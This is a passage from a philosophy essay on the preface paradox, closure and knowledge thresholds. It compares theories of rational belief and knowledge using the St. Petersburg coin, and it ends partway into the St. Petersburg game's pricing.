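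It makes no difference how good Xin's evidence is for each true claim, as long as it falls short of certainty. She may have seen the dog in her yard in good light and read about the Battle of Hastings in an excellent book.

Hong presents the puzzle as a conflict between four claims:

1. Closure: whoever knows some claims can also come to know what follows from them together.
2. Wide knowledge: before the news, Xin knows all 999 true claims.
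3. Fallibility: before the news, Xin does not know that claim 1,000 is false.
4. No loss, no gain: Xin can learn that there is exactly one error without losing her knowledge of any true claim, and without becoming able to know that claim 1,000 is false.

To derive the contradiction, we assume wide knowledge and suppose that Xin hears the news. If she stops knowing any of the true claims, she has lost knowledge, which the fourth claim rules out. If she still knows them all, then by closure she can know that claim 1,000 is false. By fallibility, she did not know this before, so she has gained knowledge, which the fourth claim also rules out.

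Fallibility is hard to deny, since Xin believes claim 1,000 and people sometimes believe falsehoods. Any solution therefore has to reject one of the other three.

### Losing knowledge through good news

One response is that Xin knew all 999 true claims until she heard about the error. New information can destroy knowledge. If her book had only three claims, each with a probability of 0.99, learning that exactly one was false would lower the probability of each to 2/3. She would then plausibly know none of them.

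In a book of N claims, the news changes the probability of each to 1 − 1/N. This is an increase whenever the book has more than 100 claims. For Xin's 1,000 claims, the probability of each rises from 0.99 to 0.999. She would be losing knowledge of claims that she now has more reason to believe. Hong objects that this violates a plausible principle about defeat, the loss of knowledge through new evidence. If someone knows p, evidence E does not defeat that knowledge when

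P(p | E) > P(p)

that is, when p is more probable given E than it was before.

His example is a birthday party. A thousand reliable friends tell you whether they are coming, and 500 say yes and 500 say no. You expect a few of them to change their minds, but John says he is coming and you think you know he will. Then you learn that only one friend will change their mind. It would be strange if you no longer knew that John was coming. If you did lose that knowledge, you would also lose it about every other friend, since you have the same kind of evidence about each of them.

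Losing a belief after an unsurprising discovery is not strange in itself. *Belief revision normalized*, by Goodman and Salow, describes a bag that contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. You draw balls one at a time, putting each one back, until a red ball finally justifies believing that the bag has more red balls than black. If the next ball is black, you should give up that belief, although a black ball was compatible with everything you believed. But the black ball lowers that belief's probability, whereas the discoveries in Xin's case and at the party raise the probability of the belief that is lost.

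Someone who thinks Xin loses her knowledge can reply that the news makes her book like a lottery. Exactly one of its 1,000 claims is false, each is equally likely to be the false one, and many people deny that anyone can know that a given ticket will lose, however large the lottery. Hong would answer that Xin's reason for believing in the dog is still that she can see it, not a statistic about a thousand claims. This seems right, though it leaves open whether the statistic could undermine that reason.

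In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) consider but do not endorse a theory that gives the loss a more principled basis. In their framework, a person can rule out situations that are sufficiently less normal than their own. Suppose Bjorn weighs himself and takes his temperature. If the scale is badly wrong but the thermometer works, he should still know his temperature, and if only the scale works, he should still know his weight. One way to get both results is to count a situation as at least as normal as another only if it is at least as normal in every respect.

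If each claim in Xin's book counts as a separate respect, the theory implies that she knows all 999 true claims before the news, despite the error in the other one, because an error in any of the 999 would be an abnormality that her actual situation does not have. After the good news, 1,000 possibilities remain, each with one error in a different claim. None is more normal than another, so she cannot rule out any of them and no longer knows any of the 999 true claims.

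### Knowing an improbable conjunction

Even if the news destroys Xin's knowledge, a problem remains about what she knew before she heard it. By closure, someone who knew all 999 true claims could also know their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.00004. But Xin is justified in believing that the conjunction is false, and it seems nobody can know a claim while being justified in believing it is false. The argument also works with the weaker premise that Xin is not justified in believing the conjunction, since knowledge seems to require justification. Anyone who accepts both closure and wide knowledge has to answer these arguments.

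Timothy Williamson offers an answer with his thesis that a person's evidence is exactly what they know, usually written E = K. Any claim has probability 1 given evidence that includes it. So if Xin knows the 999 claims, their conjunction has probability 1 on her evidence, and the figure of 0.00004 leaves out most of what she knows. After the news, claim 1,000 has probability 0, and she can know where the error is.

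Williamson can also explain why modesty seems appropriate. People often do not know that they know something. Even if Xin knows all 999 claims, it may be very improbable, given what she knows, that she knows them all. Believing long conjunctions would also be a bad habit, because she would do it just as readily when she seemed to know every claim but did not.

Hong likes much of this explanation but objects to E = K. Suppose Anne has examined 1,000 emeralds, all green, and so knows that all emeralds are green. Bill has examined the same emeralds and 1,000 more, so he seems to have more evidence that all emeralds are green. But according to E = K, the generalisation is already part of Anne's evidence, so it has probability 1 for her and no further emerald could support it.

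It is also hard to see why Anne should ever test what she knows, even to find out whether she really knows it. She can already deduce that the next emerald will be green, so that also has a probability of 1 for her, and learning something with a probability of 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Yet doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain before anyone published a randomised trial of a medicine, and testing aspirin in such a trial would not have been pointless.

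A defender of E = K could say that Bill's knowledge is more secure than Anne's, not better supported. Whether or not that reply works, the preface case does not depend on the word "evidence". Goodman and Salow distinguish evidence from what people know on the basis of it, but they would accept the term "starting points" instead. Xin's starting points are what she has seen, read and been told, and given these, it is almost certain that her book contains an error. She needs probabilities of this kind to decide which claims to check again.

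Another way to defend wide knowledge is to accept that people can know things they have good reason to disbelieve. Donahue (2019), in *Knowledge exclusion and the rationality of belief*, rejects the principle that nobody who knows a claim also believes its opposite. As Hong reports the argument, Donahue considers an author who knows every claim in her book and comes to know their conjunction by deducing it, even though the errors in her earlier books are excellent evidence that it is false. Donahue uses Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's idea of unreasonable knowledge to explain why this sounds wrong. The author deserves criticism for a habit that usually leads to error, but here it has given her knowledge.

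Hong replies that this explanation could be used to defend almost any true belief as knowledge. Suppose Jack believes that the number of stars is odd because he likes odd numbers, and happens to be right. We could say that Jack knows this too, and merely deserves criticism for how he formed the belief. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the author, unlike Jack, deduced her belief from things she knew. But Donahue's view still has a consequence that is hard to accept, which is that after the news, Xin could know that claim 1,000 is false even though the probability that it is false, given all her evidence, is only 0.001.

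### Giving up closure

Someone who rejects closure can say that Xin knows all 999 true claims, both before and after the news, but cannot combine them. The arithmetic from the threshold view fits this well. After the news, each of the 999 claims has a 0.001 chance of being false, and these chances add up to 0.999. This guarantees only that the conclusion that claim 1,000 is false has a probability of at least 0.001, and its actual probability is exactly 0.001.

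Closure is harder to give up for knowledge than for belief. If Xin knows all her premises, they are all true, so a valid deduction from them cannot lead her to a false conclusion. If she reasons perfectly from known truths to a further truth, it is odd to say that she doesn't know it. Someone who rejects closure can answer that knowledge requires avoiding a large risk of being wrong, as well as being right, and that Xin's conclusion would have been false if the error had been almost anywhere else.

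This position seems reasonable. Hong does little to refute it beyond repeating Kripke's joke, and suggests that opponents of closure read his paper as exploring what supporters of closure should say about Xin. The opponents face the same difficulty that the threshold view had with belief, because a historian cannot tell from a list of known facts how many of them are safe to combine.

### Why changing the standards does not help

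Hong keeps closure and rejects wide knowledge. His view, which he calls Socraticism, holds that we do not know a lot, where "a lot" means many claims that are largely independent of one another. Someone who knows that it is raining also knows that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or windy, and so on, but this is not knowing a lot. The view applies to everyone, since most people have picked up at least one false belief in the past week without knowing which it is.

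Unlike a sceptic, Hong thinks that people know many ordinary things that they are not certain of. He reconciles this with Socraticism through contextualism, the view that the word "knows" can express different relations in different conversations. Contextualists often use the example of a parked car. You can truly say that you know where your car is, but once someone mentions thieves, you may hesitate to say that you know nobody has stolen it. If the meaning of "knows" has changed between the two statements, closure can hold in each conversation.

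Contextualists have to say something unusual about Xin's case. For each true claim, "Xin knows it" must be true in some conversation, but there must be no conversation in which it is true of all 999. If there were one, closure would make "Xin can know that claim 1,000 is false" true in it too, and that sentence does not seem true in any conversation.

On Keith DeRose's version of contextualism, how strong evidence must be for knowledge depends on the conversation. This does not help, because Xin's evidence is equally strong for every true claim. She therefore knows all 999 under low standards and none under high standards. DeRose could say that mentioning her inability to find the error always raises the standards. But we can deny that Xin knows claim 1,000 is false without doubting that she knows her own name.

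David Lewis thought that the possibilities people may ignore vary from one conversation to another. On his account, a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, apart from those that the conversation allows people to ignore. Nobody may ignore what is actually the case. If two possibilities resemble each other in a way that stands out in the conversation, people may ignore one only if they may ignore the other. These two rules explain why nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose, since its winning resembles the actual outcome, in which some other ticket wins.

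Some conversations will give the same result for Xin, because an error in claim 1 resembles the actual error in claim 1,000. But suppose claim 1,000 is about the weather and all the others are about major historical events. In some conversations, an error about the weather might not seem to resemble an error about history. Lewis's rules would then allow people to ignore all the possible errors about history, and Xin could work out that the weather claim was false.

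John Hawthorne proposed an additional rule to limit this. If a claim has, or should have, a sufficiently high credence, nobody may ignore every way it could be true. Xin should be 99.9 percent confident that the error is somewhere in the first 999 claims, so she may not ignore all 999 possibilities. Hong counts a credence of 0.9 as sufficiently high and says that Xin could then ignore at most 100 of them. But under the rule as worded, she could ignore up to 899. The threshold would have to be near 0.1 to limit her to about 100.

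Even with a suitable level, the rule limits only which possibilities Xin can ignore. Her evidence can still rule out the others. Suppose one of her claims is that a friend has emailed her a program that prints *Hamlet*, and the friend wonders aloud whether she attached a random text generator by mistake. Xin can no longer ignore this possibility, but she can rule it out by running the program a few times and getting *Hamlet* each time. If she has evidence this good for every true claim, she can still know all 999.

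Lewis could insist that the evidence does not strictly eliminate the random generator, which could have produced *Hamlet* every time by chance. Hawthorne's rule would then limit what Xin knows. But if elimination were that strict, you would stop knowing that a person wrote an article as soon as its author joked that a random generator had written it. Hong concludes that the limit should apply to what a person can rule out.

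### Changing the question

The question-relative rule sets such a limit by requiring that the possibilities a person leaves open have a high enough total probability. As with belief, Xin knows each of the 999 true claims relative to the question of whether that claim is true, but she doesn't know all of them relative to any single question.

If knowledge requires a probability of at least 10/11 (about 0.91), Xin could know at most nine of her independent claims together before the news. After the news, the claims are no longer independent, and the probability that a given k of them are all true is 1 − k/1,000, which is greater than 10/11 as long as k is no more than 90. If the question is whether claims 1 to 90 are all true, the probability of "yes" is 0.91, just over ten times that of "no", and Xin knows all ninety. She is right to be delighted, because the news has greatly increased what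 she can know at once. She still cannot know all 999 together, because the probability that they are all true is only 0.001.

However, someone who hears that exactly one claim is false will naturally ask which one. All 1,000 answers are equally probable, so Xin cannot rule any of them out. Relative to this question, she does not know that there is a dog in her yard. Hong can say that Xin has not lost any knowledge, because she did not know this before the news either, relative to a question about exactly which claims were true. But someone who heard the conversation might well say that Xin knew about the dog until the news raised the question of which claim was false. So the theory avoids the loss of knowledge only if we keep the question fixed.

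Without contextualism, Socraticism is much harder to accept. A person could know perhaps a hundred independent things and nothing else. Hong agrees that this would be bad, even if it is not quite scepticism.

### What has to be added to belief

A rule for belief does not yet say what a person knows, since a rational belief can be false. In Hong's definition, an answer to the question remains open, as far as a person's knowledge goes, if at least one of two things is true:

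- the person's rational beliefs leave it open
- the true answer is no more than ten times as probable as it is.

A person knows whatever is true on all the open answers. The true answer always remains open, so nobody can know anything false. Any answer that belief leaves open is also open for knowledge, so knowledge requires rational belief. Relative to one question, closure holds for knowledge for the same reason it holds for belief.

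Hong's example is someone looking at a wall that appears red. It might be red, it might be a white wall under trick lighting, or the person might be a brain in a vat with no wall in front of them. Let the probabilities be 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. The person believes that the wall is red in all three cases, but knows different things:

| What is true | Answers that stay open | What the person knows |
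|---|---|---|
| The wall is red | Red | The wall is red |
| The wall is white under trick lighting | Red, white | They are not a brain in a vat |
| They are a brain in a vat | All three | Only what was already certain |

A simpler rule, on which knowledge leaves open only the true answer and whatever belief leaves open, would make every justified true belief count as knowledge. Philosophers have widely rejected that view since Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963. Suppose you look at a clock at noon and it reads twelve, but it stopped days ago. You justifiably and correctly believe that it is about noon, but you do not know it. Goodman and Salow explain this by pointing out that it would be no less normal to come across the stopped clock at 12:15. That possibility is at least as plausible as what is actually happening, so it has to stay open.

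This explanation depends on a detailed question, such as what time it is and whether the clock is working. If the question is only whether it is about noon, there are just two answers, and "yes" is true and highly probable, so you count as knowing it even though the clock has stopped. Goodman and Salow consider excluding yes-or-no questions because of cases like this. Hong's solution faces the same problem, because he uses yes-or-no questions to show that Xin knows each true claim. If she learned one of these claims from a stopped clock, she would still count as knowing it. More detailed questions would avoid this in many cases, but Hong would then need to find a suitable question for each of the 999 claims.

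### How much room for error knowledge needs

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can rule out answers that are less plausible than the truth, but not much less. Hong holds that the person can't, in line with Williamson's view that knowledge requires a margin for error. On a version that follows Robert Stalnaker, the person can rule them out unless they are compatible with what the person believes. Both versions give the same result for the red wall, because the gaps between the three probabilities are so large.

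They disagree about measurements. Suppose Bjorn weighs exactly 175 pounds and steps on two similar scales, one after the other. The first reads 175 and the second 177. Goodman and Salow measure how abnormal a possibility is by adding the squares of the two scales' errors. If it takes a difference of more than 4 in this total for one possibility to be sufficiently more normal than another, Bjorn knows that his weight in pounds is in the following ranges:

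| | After the first reading | After both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's version | 173 to 177 | 174.6 to 177.4 |
| Williamson's version | 172.2 to 177.8 | 174.3 to 177.7 |

On Stalnaker's version, Bjorn at first knows that he weighs no more than 177 pounds, but loses this knowledge when the second scale gives too high a reading. On Williamson's version, he loses no knowledge in this example, because he knew less to begin with. But what he knew after the first reading then depended on how accurate the second scale would be, which sounds odd. Goodman and Salow nonetheless think this is the right result. An attraction of Stalnaker's version is that, if people's evidence always shows them what their evidence is, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

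Bjorn's loss on Stalnaker's version does not violate Hong's principle about defeat, because the second reading makes a weight above 177 more probable. But Hong's definition of knowledge conflicts with the principle in other cases. Suppose a librarian wants to know which of ten scribes copied a manuscript. The probability is 0.74 for scribe A, 0.18 for scribe B and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A, B and one of the eight were monks, and the other seven were laymen, so the probability that a monk copied it is 0.93. B actually copied it. The librarian can rule out everyone but A and B, and so knows that a monk copied it.

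New evidence then clears A and six of the laymen. The probability is now 0.90 for B and 0.05 each for the remaining monk and layman, so the probability that a monk copied the manuscript has risen to 0.95. But B's 0.90 is below the minimum of 0.91, so the other two remain open possibilities, and the librarian no longer knows that the scribe was a monk. If Hong's definition is correct, then, the defeat principle has exceptions. His argument that Xin keeps her knowledge has to rest on the details of her situation, and on how strange it would be for her to stop knowing that John was coming to the party.

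### Whether Xin can still know a lot

People often say things like "Ask Jill, she knows a lot about physics", and Socraticism seems to make all such remarks false. Hong considers calling them false but useful because they direct people to someone who can answer their questions. He sees this as a drawback and prefers to treat the remarks as true. As with "The author believes every claim in the book", the question can vary from one claim to the next. The remark about Jill then means that, for many truths about physics, she knows the answer to the question of whether that truth holds. "Xin knows a lot" is true in the same way. It is false only if it means that she knows many independent things relative to one question.

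This is a good account of what people want from Jill when they ask her separate questions. But they may also want her to combine what she knows, for instance to predict whether a bridge will stand, and then it matters how many facts she can know together. If the prediction relied on twenty independent facts, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them were true would be only 0.82, and Jill could not know all twenty at once. If each had a probability of 0.999, that probability would be 0.98, and she could.

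## Testing belief and knowledge on the St. Petersburg coin

Xin could not know very many independent things together. The St. Petersburg coin raises a similar problem about a single process, even without prizes. You know that someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that heads comes within n flips is 1 − (½)ⁿ, or about 0.999999 for 20 flips. A theory of belief and knowledge should specify what you may conclude about when the flipping will stop.

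### Knowing that the flipping will stop

It seems easy to know that the coin will land heads within the first 1,000 flips. *Knowing Against the Odds* (Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne 2014) shows that such knowledge conflicts with an attractive principle. In the paper's version, someone has 1,000 fair coins and flips them in order until one lands heads. In fact, the second coin will land heads. The chance of reaching coin 1,000 is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so you appear to know that the flipper won't reach it.

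The principle is that if you know a coin is fair, you can know that it won't land tails only if you know that nobody will flip it.

We can now work backwards from the last coin. You know that the flipper won't reach coin 1,000. If coin 999 landed tails, the flipper would reach coin 1,000, so you know that coin 999 won't land tails. By the principle, you must then know that the flipper won't reach coin 999. Repeating these two steps for each earlier coin leads to the conclusion that you know the flipper won't flip coin 1, even though the flipper is about to flip it.

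Anyone who keeps the principle must therefore deny that you know the flipper won't reach coin 1,000. The argument works for a row of any length, so you could never know that the flipping would stop by any given flip. A non-sceptic has to reject the principle. Then there is a first coin in the row that you know the flipper won't reach, though it may be vague which coin that is. You know that the coin just before it won't land tails, even though you know it is fair and, for all you know, the flipper will flip it.

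Dorr and colleagues think the sceptical answer would also apply to ordinary knowledge of the future. Suppose a maple sheds all its leaves every winter, so you know that a particular leaf will be gone by February. In any given hour, a leaf that is still on the tree will probably stay there for another hour. If you accept the principle about coins, you should presumably also accept that if, for all you know, the leaf will still be there at the start of an hour, then for all you know it will still be there at the end. Repeating this step for each hour until February leads to the conclusion that you don't know the leaf will fall by then.

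Some philosophers already think that people know very little about the future, but they usually accept that people can have justified beliefs about it. The same argument threatens those beliefs if having justification for believing that a fair coin won't land tails requires having justification for believing that nobody will flip it. Smith (2018) defends this principle in *Coin Trials*. He argues that it need not lead to scepticism about the future, and outlines a theory of justification on which the principle is true and people still have justification for many such beliefs.

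### Why the principle fails

Coin 7 lands tails only if the first seven coins all land tails, which has a probability of 1/128. The flipper reaches coin 7 if the first six land tails, which has a probability of 1/64. "Coin 7 won't land tails" is therefore 0.992 probable, while "the flipper won't reach coin 7" is 0.984 probable. The problem with the principle is that a person who requires a probability of 0.99 can accept the first claim and not the second. In *At the threshold of knowledge*, Rothschild and Spectre argue that a probability threshold on knowledge gives an independent reason to reject the principle.

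Before the game starts, the chance that coin 7 will land tails is tiny. The principle is tempting because we picture the coin already in the air, when that chance is ½. Dorr and colleagues use another case to show that someone can know a claim even if, given some possibility they cannot rule out, it has a substantial chance of being false. Jack has tens of thousands of acquaintances, and one of them, Jill, will be struck by lightning next week. Jack won't be, and we would normally say he knows this. He cannot rule out that lightning will strike either him or Jill, because it is true. Given that possibility, the chance that lightning strikes him is substantial, but he still knows that it won't.

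They can keep the more modest principle that you don't know something won't happen if you know there is a substantial chance it will. They also find it extremely plausible that if the flipper will in fact flip a fair coin, then for all you know it will land tails. This weaker principle does not create the puzzle, because the flipper will never flip the late coins in the row.

### Bacon's reply

Bacon (2014), in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, accepts the non-sceptical answer and asks what such knowledge would be like. In his version, 1,000 fair coins on different planets will all be flipped tomorrow. A non-sceptic should say that you can rule out at least one sequence of results, such as all heads. But every sequence is equally probable, so it is hard to see why you could rule out some and not others.

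One might answer that all heads would be surprising. In reply, Bacon replaces the coins with blank metal discs. Each disc may have different scratches on its two sides, but the discs share no "heads" side, so no sequence of results stands out. The only relevant difference left between the sequences is how closely they match what will actually happen.

He supports this idea with three assumptions about what happens when you see how one coin lands:

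- You learn how that coin landed and lose none of your earlier knowledge.
- You can't thereby rule out a combination of results for other coins that was open before.
- No coin tells you more than any other.

Together these imply that the sequences you can't rule out are exactly those that differ from the actual one in at most k places, for some fixed number k. Bacon argues that k is at most about 10, because it seems possible to know that ten particular coins won't all land heads. All ten landing heads is as improbable as winning a lottery with 1,024 tickets.

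If k is 10, about 99 percent of the open sequences differ from the actual one in exactly ten of the 1,000 places. Any given coin therefore matches its actual result in about 99 percent of the open sequences. So given everything you know, the probability that coin 1 will land tails is about 0.99 if it will in fact land tails, and about 0.01 if it will land heads. But nobody should bet on a fair coin at those odds. Bacon concludes that such probabilities cannot guide betting, and proposes that evidence should include only what already has a chance of 1. The betting problem is another difficulty for Williamson's thesis that a person's evidence is whatever they know.

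Bacon's account preserves closure, but it severely breaches the minimum probability requirement. When k is 10, the claim that one of the open sequences will occur has a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁷⁷, given only that the coins are fair. Counting this claim as knowable is an even worse breach than counting Xin as knowing all 999 truths in her book. The account also implies that if all 1,000 coins landed heads, you would have been in a position to know that at least 990 would. Bacon points out that nobody would believe this, and so nobody would know it, but it is still hard to accept that anyone could have known it.

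### What the rules let you believe

For the single coin, the natural question is on which flip the first heads will come. The theories give very different answers:

| Theory | Strongest belief before the first flip | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question-relative rule, minimum 0.99 | Heads within seven flips | 0.992 |
| Hong's version, factor of ten | Heads within four flips | 0.9375 |
| Ratio rule, ratio of 10 | Heads within four flips | 0.9375 |
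| Stability theory, in Goodman and Salow's version | Heads on the first flip, or nothing | 0.5 |
| Threshold view, threshold 0.99 | No strongest belief | None |

On the question-relative rule, you add up the probabilities of the flips, starting with the most probable, until the total is high enough. The first six total only 0.984, so you also need the seventh, which brings the total to 0.992. Goodman and Salow's repaired version gives the same result, because flip 8 is 128 times less probable than flip 1, while flip 7 is only 64 times less probable.

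Hong's list starts with flip 1 and every outcome at least a tenth as probable. Flip 4 is an eighth as probable as flip 1, and flip 5 is a sixteenth as probable, so the first four flips are on the list. Their probabilities add up to 0.9375, which is above his minimum of 0.91, so he doesn't need to add more.

On this coin, the ratio rule cannot lead to an improbable belief. With a ratio of r, you rule out the first heads coming on a given flip only if it is more than r times as likely to come on flip 1. The first heads is as likely to come on any given flip as on all later flips combined, so the outcomes you rule out have a total probability of less than 1/r. With a ratio of 100, you believe that heads will come within seven flips, as you do under the question-relative rule.

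The threshold view lets you believe that heads will come within seven flips. But "the first heads won't come on flip 7" has the same probability, 127/128, so you believe that as well. For each later flip, you also believe that the first heads won't come on that flip. A strongest belief would have to entail all of these beliefs, so it could leave open only the first six flips. Its probability would then be at most 0.984, which is too low for belief. The same problem arises at any threshold between ½ and 1, because "within m flips" and "not on flip m" both have a probability of 1 − (½)ᵐ and so qualify together.

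### The stability theory's single belief

Leitgeb's stability theory does much worse here than on the preface case. Suppose your strongest belief is that heads will come within seven flips, and the first six flips land tails. This is compatible with your belief, which is now true only if the seventh flip lands heads. The belief is therefore stable only if a probability of ½ is high enough for belief. But then you could have believed from the start that the first flip would land heads, so "within seven flips" was not your strongest belief.

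The same argument works for any number of flips above one. Goodman and Salow, who credit the result to Kelly and Lin, conclude that the only non-trivial belief the theory allows is that the flipper will flip the coin just once. If belief requires a probability above ½, the theory also rules out this belief for a fair coin, because the probability of a single flip is exactly ½.

They use one threshold for both belief and stability. Leitgeb's own theory lets someone hold a belief that is more probable than stability requires, but this helps only if the coin is biased towards heads. If heads has a probability of 0.51 on each flip, each flip is more likely to give the first heads than all the later flips together, so the belief that the coin will land heads within seven flips is stable. At 0.49, no such belief is stable, however many flips it allows. Such a small difference in bias should not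 have so large an effect on what you may believe.

### After the first tails

Suppose you use the question-relative rule with a minimum of 0.99. You start out believing that heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, you are in the same position as before, one flip later, so you now believe that heads will come on one of flips 2 to 8. You have given up your original belief after learning something compatible with everything you believed. AGM forbids this, under a principle often called preservation.

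Goodman and Salow think preservation should fail in this case, and they seem right. If you kept your original belief through six tails, you would have to believe that the seventh flip would land heads, and nobody should believe that of a fair coin. Hong's version and the ratio rule also violate preservation, since they replace flips 1 to 4 with flips 2 to 5 if the first flip lands tails. You can't predict before the first flip that you will lose your belief, because the coin is just as likely to land heads.

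A radioactive atom with an average lifetime of one year resembles the coin, because waiting doesn't bring it any closer to decay. People tend to believe that such an atom won't decay in the next second. But you can never believe this if you leave open the most probable moments first, because the earliest moments are the most probable. With a minimum total probability of 0.99, you believe only that the atom will decay within about 4.6 years, and leave open that it will decay immediately.

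Goodman and Salow get the natural belief by asking how much longer the atom will last and measuring that time by its order of magnitude. With the same minimum, you then believe that it will last between about three days and 6.6 years more, however long it has already lasted. They cite research suggesting that people perceive durations this way. This makes the choice of scale less arbitrary, but the belief still depends on that choice, which the probabilities do not settle.

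### Being told what you already believe

You walk away before the first flip. A reliable friend later tells you that heads came within seven flips, which you already believed. The probability that it took seven is now 1/127, or about 0.008, so you can rule that out too and believe that heads came within six. If your friend then confirms that, you learn nothing further, because the probability that it took all six is now 1/63, or about 0.016, which is too high to ignore.

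This case violates the principle that discovering that one of your beliefs is true should not give you any new beliefs. The friend's news turns a belief with a probability of 0.992 into a certainty, and Goodman and Salow argue that firmer evidence should allow further conclusions. The failure still looks stranger than the failure of preservation, because you already believed what the friend told you.

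This is reasonable if we want people to believe as much as the minimum probability allows, but other policies are reasonable too. On this coin, the ratio rule and Hong's version give you no new beliefs when a friend confirms that heads came within four flips, because the first heads is still only eight times less likely to come on flip 4 than on flip 1. That seems slightly more natural, but it is hardly a reason to reject the question-relative rule, which never makes you give up a belief when you learn that another is true. The friend's report therefore does not violate the fifth requirement.

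A bag contains a fair coin and a double-headed one. You take one out without looking, flip it 100 times and see 100 heads. If the coin is double-headed, you surely now know that it is. In *Inductive Knowledge*, Bacon (2018) argues that anyone who accepts closure and wants to avoid scepticism about such cases must say either that you knew beforehand that a fair coin wouldn't produce 100 heads, or that your observations taught you more than the results of the flips.

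In Goodman and Salow's theory, what you can rule out in advance depends on the question you ask. If you ask whether the coin is fair and how many heads will come up, "fair, with 100 heads" is far less probable than nearly every other answer, so you can rule it out. If you ask instead for the exact sequence, every sequence from a fair coin is equally probable, so you can't rule out any of them. When you later see 100 heads, you come to know that the coin is double-headed, even though for all you knew beforehand, a fair coin would produce exactly those results. Dorr and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could gain knowledge by inference in this way. It does seem odd, but it is easier to accept given that the probability that the coin is fair has fallen from one half to less than 1 in 10³⁰.

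### Knowledge that depends on the outcome

Before the first flip, your knowledge about the coin depends on how it will land, but your beliefs don't. On Hong's definition, you can rule out a flip only if it is more than ten times less probable than the one on which heads will first come. Suppose heads will first come on flip 20. Flip 23 is eight times less probable than flip 20, so you can't rule it out, but flip 24 is sixteen times less probable, so you can. You therefore know only that heads will come by flip 23, and your belief that it will come within four flips is false.

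The table compares this result with the two definitions of knowledge that Goodman and Salow consider, using a minimum of 0.99. Williamson's version keeps a margin for error, while Stalnaker's does not.

| First heads actually comes on | Known on Hong's definition | Known on Williamson's version | Known on Stalnaker's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | By flip 4 | By flip 7 | By flip 7 |
| Flip 2 | By flip 5 | By flip 8 | By flip 7 |
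| Flip 5 | By flip 8 | By flip 11 | By flip 7 |
| Flip 20 | By flip 23 | By flip 26 | By flip 20 |

Hong's definition of knowledge is strict. Your belief that heads will come within four flips is true about 94 percent of the time, but it counts as knowledge only if the first flip lands heads, which happens half the time. If heads first comes on flip 2, your belief is still true and rational, but you know only that heads will come within five flips.

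Stalnaker's version is more generous, but it has a worse result. If the coin will in fact take 20 flips to land heads, you know in advance that heads will come by flip 20, and so you know that flip 20 won't land tails. Yet flip 20 will take place, and the coin is fair. This violates the weaker principle that Dorr and colleagues keep. The other two definitions satisfy it because they always leave open at least a few flips beyond the actual last one.

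A drawback of this view is that you can know something without being able to know that you know it. On Williamson's version, if heads will come on flip 2, you know that it will come by flip 8. But for all you know, it will come on flip 8, in which case you would know only that it will come by flip 14. So you don't know that you know it will come by flip 8. Dorr and colleagues accept this, and it seems easier to accept than the claim that you can know how a fair coin will land.

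These results all assume that the question is when heads will first come up. Suppose 1,000 coins are flipped in turn until one lands heads, and the first 999 land tails and the last lands heads. If the question was only whether coin 1,000 would land tails, the answer "no" was true and almost certain, so you count as having known it. Dorr and colleagues find it implausible that you could have known this before the flipping began. As in the stopped clock case, asking a yes-or-no question makes it too easy to count as knowing the answer.

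### Several coins at once

The preface paradox returns when several people each flip a coin until it lands heads. You can believe of each person that heads will come within seven flips, but the probability that this is true of all n people is (127/128)ⁿ, which is 0.92 for ten people and 0.46 for a hundred. With 588 people, you can also believe that somebody will need more than seven flips, since the probability of that reaches 0.99.

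On the question-relative rule, you can't combine all your separate beliefs. If the minimum probability for belief is 0.99 and you ask which people will need more than seven flips, you believe that at most one will in a group of ten, and at most three in a group of a hundred. In the group of ten, it's still possible, given what you believe, that nobody will need more than seven, but you can't believe that.

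Goodman and Salow work out what you believe about ten coins for five different questions. With a minimum of 0.95, the results are as follows:

| Question | Total number of tails | Flips by the slowest person | Could all ten finish on the same flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly will happen to each coin? | 0 to 18 | 1 to 19 | Yes |
| How many coins will take how long? | 0 to 22 | 1 to 12 | Yes |
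| How many tails will there be in total? | 2 to 18 | 2 to 19 | Yes |
| How long until everyone has finished? | 1 to 70 | 2 to 8 | Yes |
| What is the largest number who will finish together? | At least 2 | At least 2 | No |

If you ask what will happen to each coin, the most probable answer is that all ten land heads on the first flip. You have to leave this outcome open, even though its probability is only 1/1,024, just as the author who asks which of the book's claims are true has to leave open that they all are. If you instead ask how many tails there will be in total, the most probable answers are eight and nine, and you can rule out zero.

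When you ask how many people will finish together, you can believe that not all ten will, but you put no upper limit on how long the game will last. You might reasonably want to believe both that the ten won't all finish together and that everyone will finish within 20 flips. The conjunction is very probable, so the minimum probability does not rule this out. But you need a question that covers both claims, such as whether they are both true. The theory allows such a question, but it is unclear why a conversation about the coins would raise it.

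## Pricing the St. Petersburg game from what one knows

If you believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips, you believe that the game will pay no more than 128 dollars. An expected-value calculation leaves out that belief. The first seven terms of the sum come to only 7 dollars, and the rest comes from longer runs that you believe won't happen. Excluding those runs would give the game a modest price. Most replies to the paradox reach a modest price in other ways, and each has a well-known weakness.

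### The standard replies

Daniel Bernoulli's reply was that extra money matters less to people the more they have. He measured the utility of money by its logarithm. If we ignore what the player already owns and use logarithms to base 2, a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of n, and the expected utility of the game is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2

If utility is logarithmic, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, the game has the same utility as 4 dollars for someone with no other wealth, so 4 dollars is the fair price. The price rises with wealth, and someone who starts with 1,000 dollars should pay up to about 10.95 dollars. Ten years before Bernoulli, Cramér had proposed using the square root of the payoff as its utility, which makes the game worth 5.83 dollars.

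In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger revived the paradox by enlarging the prizes. Suppose they are 2^(2ⁿ) dollars, or 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes the expected utility infinite again. Suitably large prizes also make it infinite for a square-root utility function, and for any other utility function without an upper limit.

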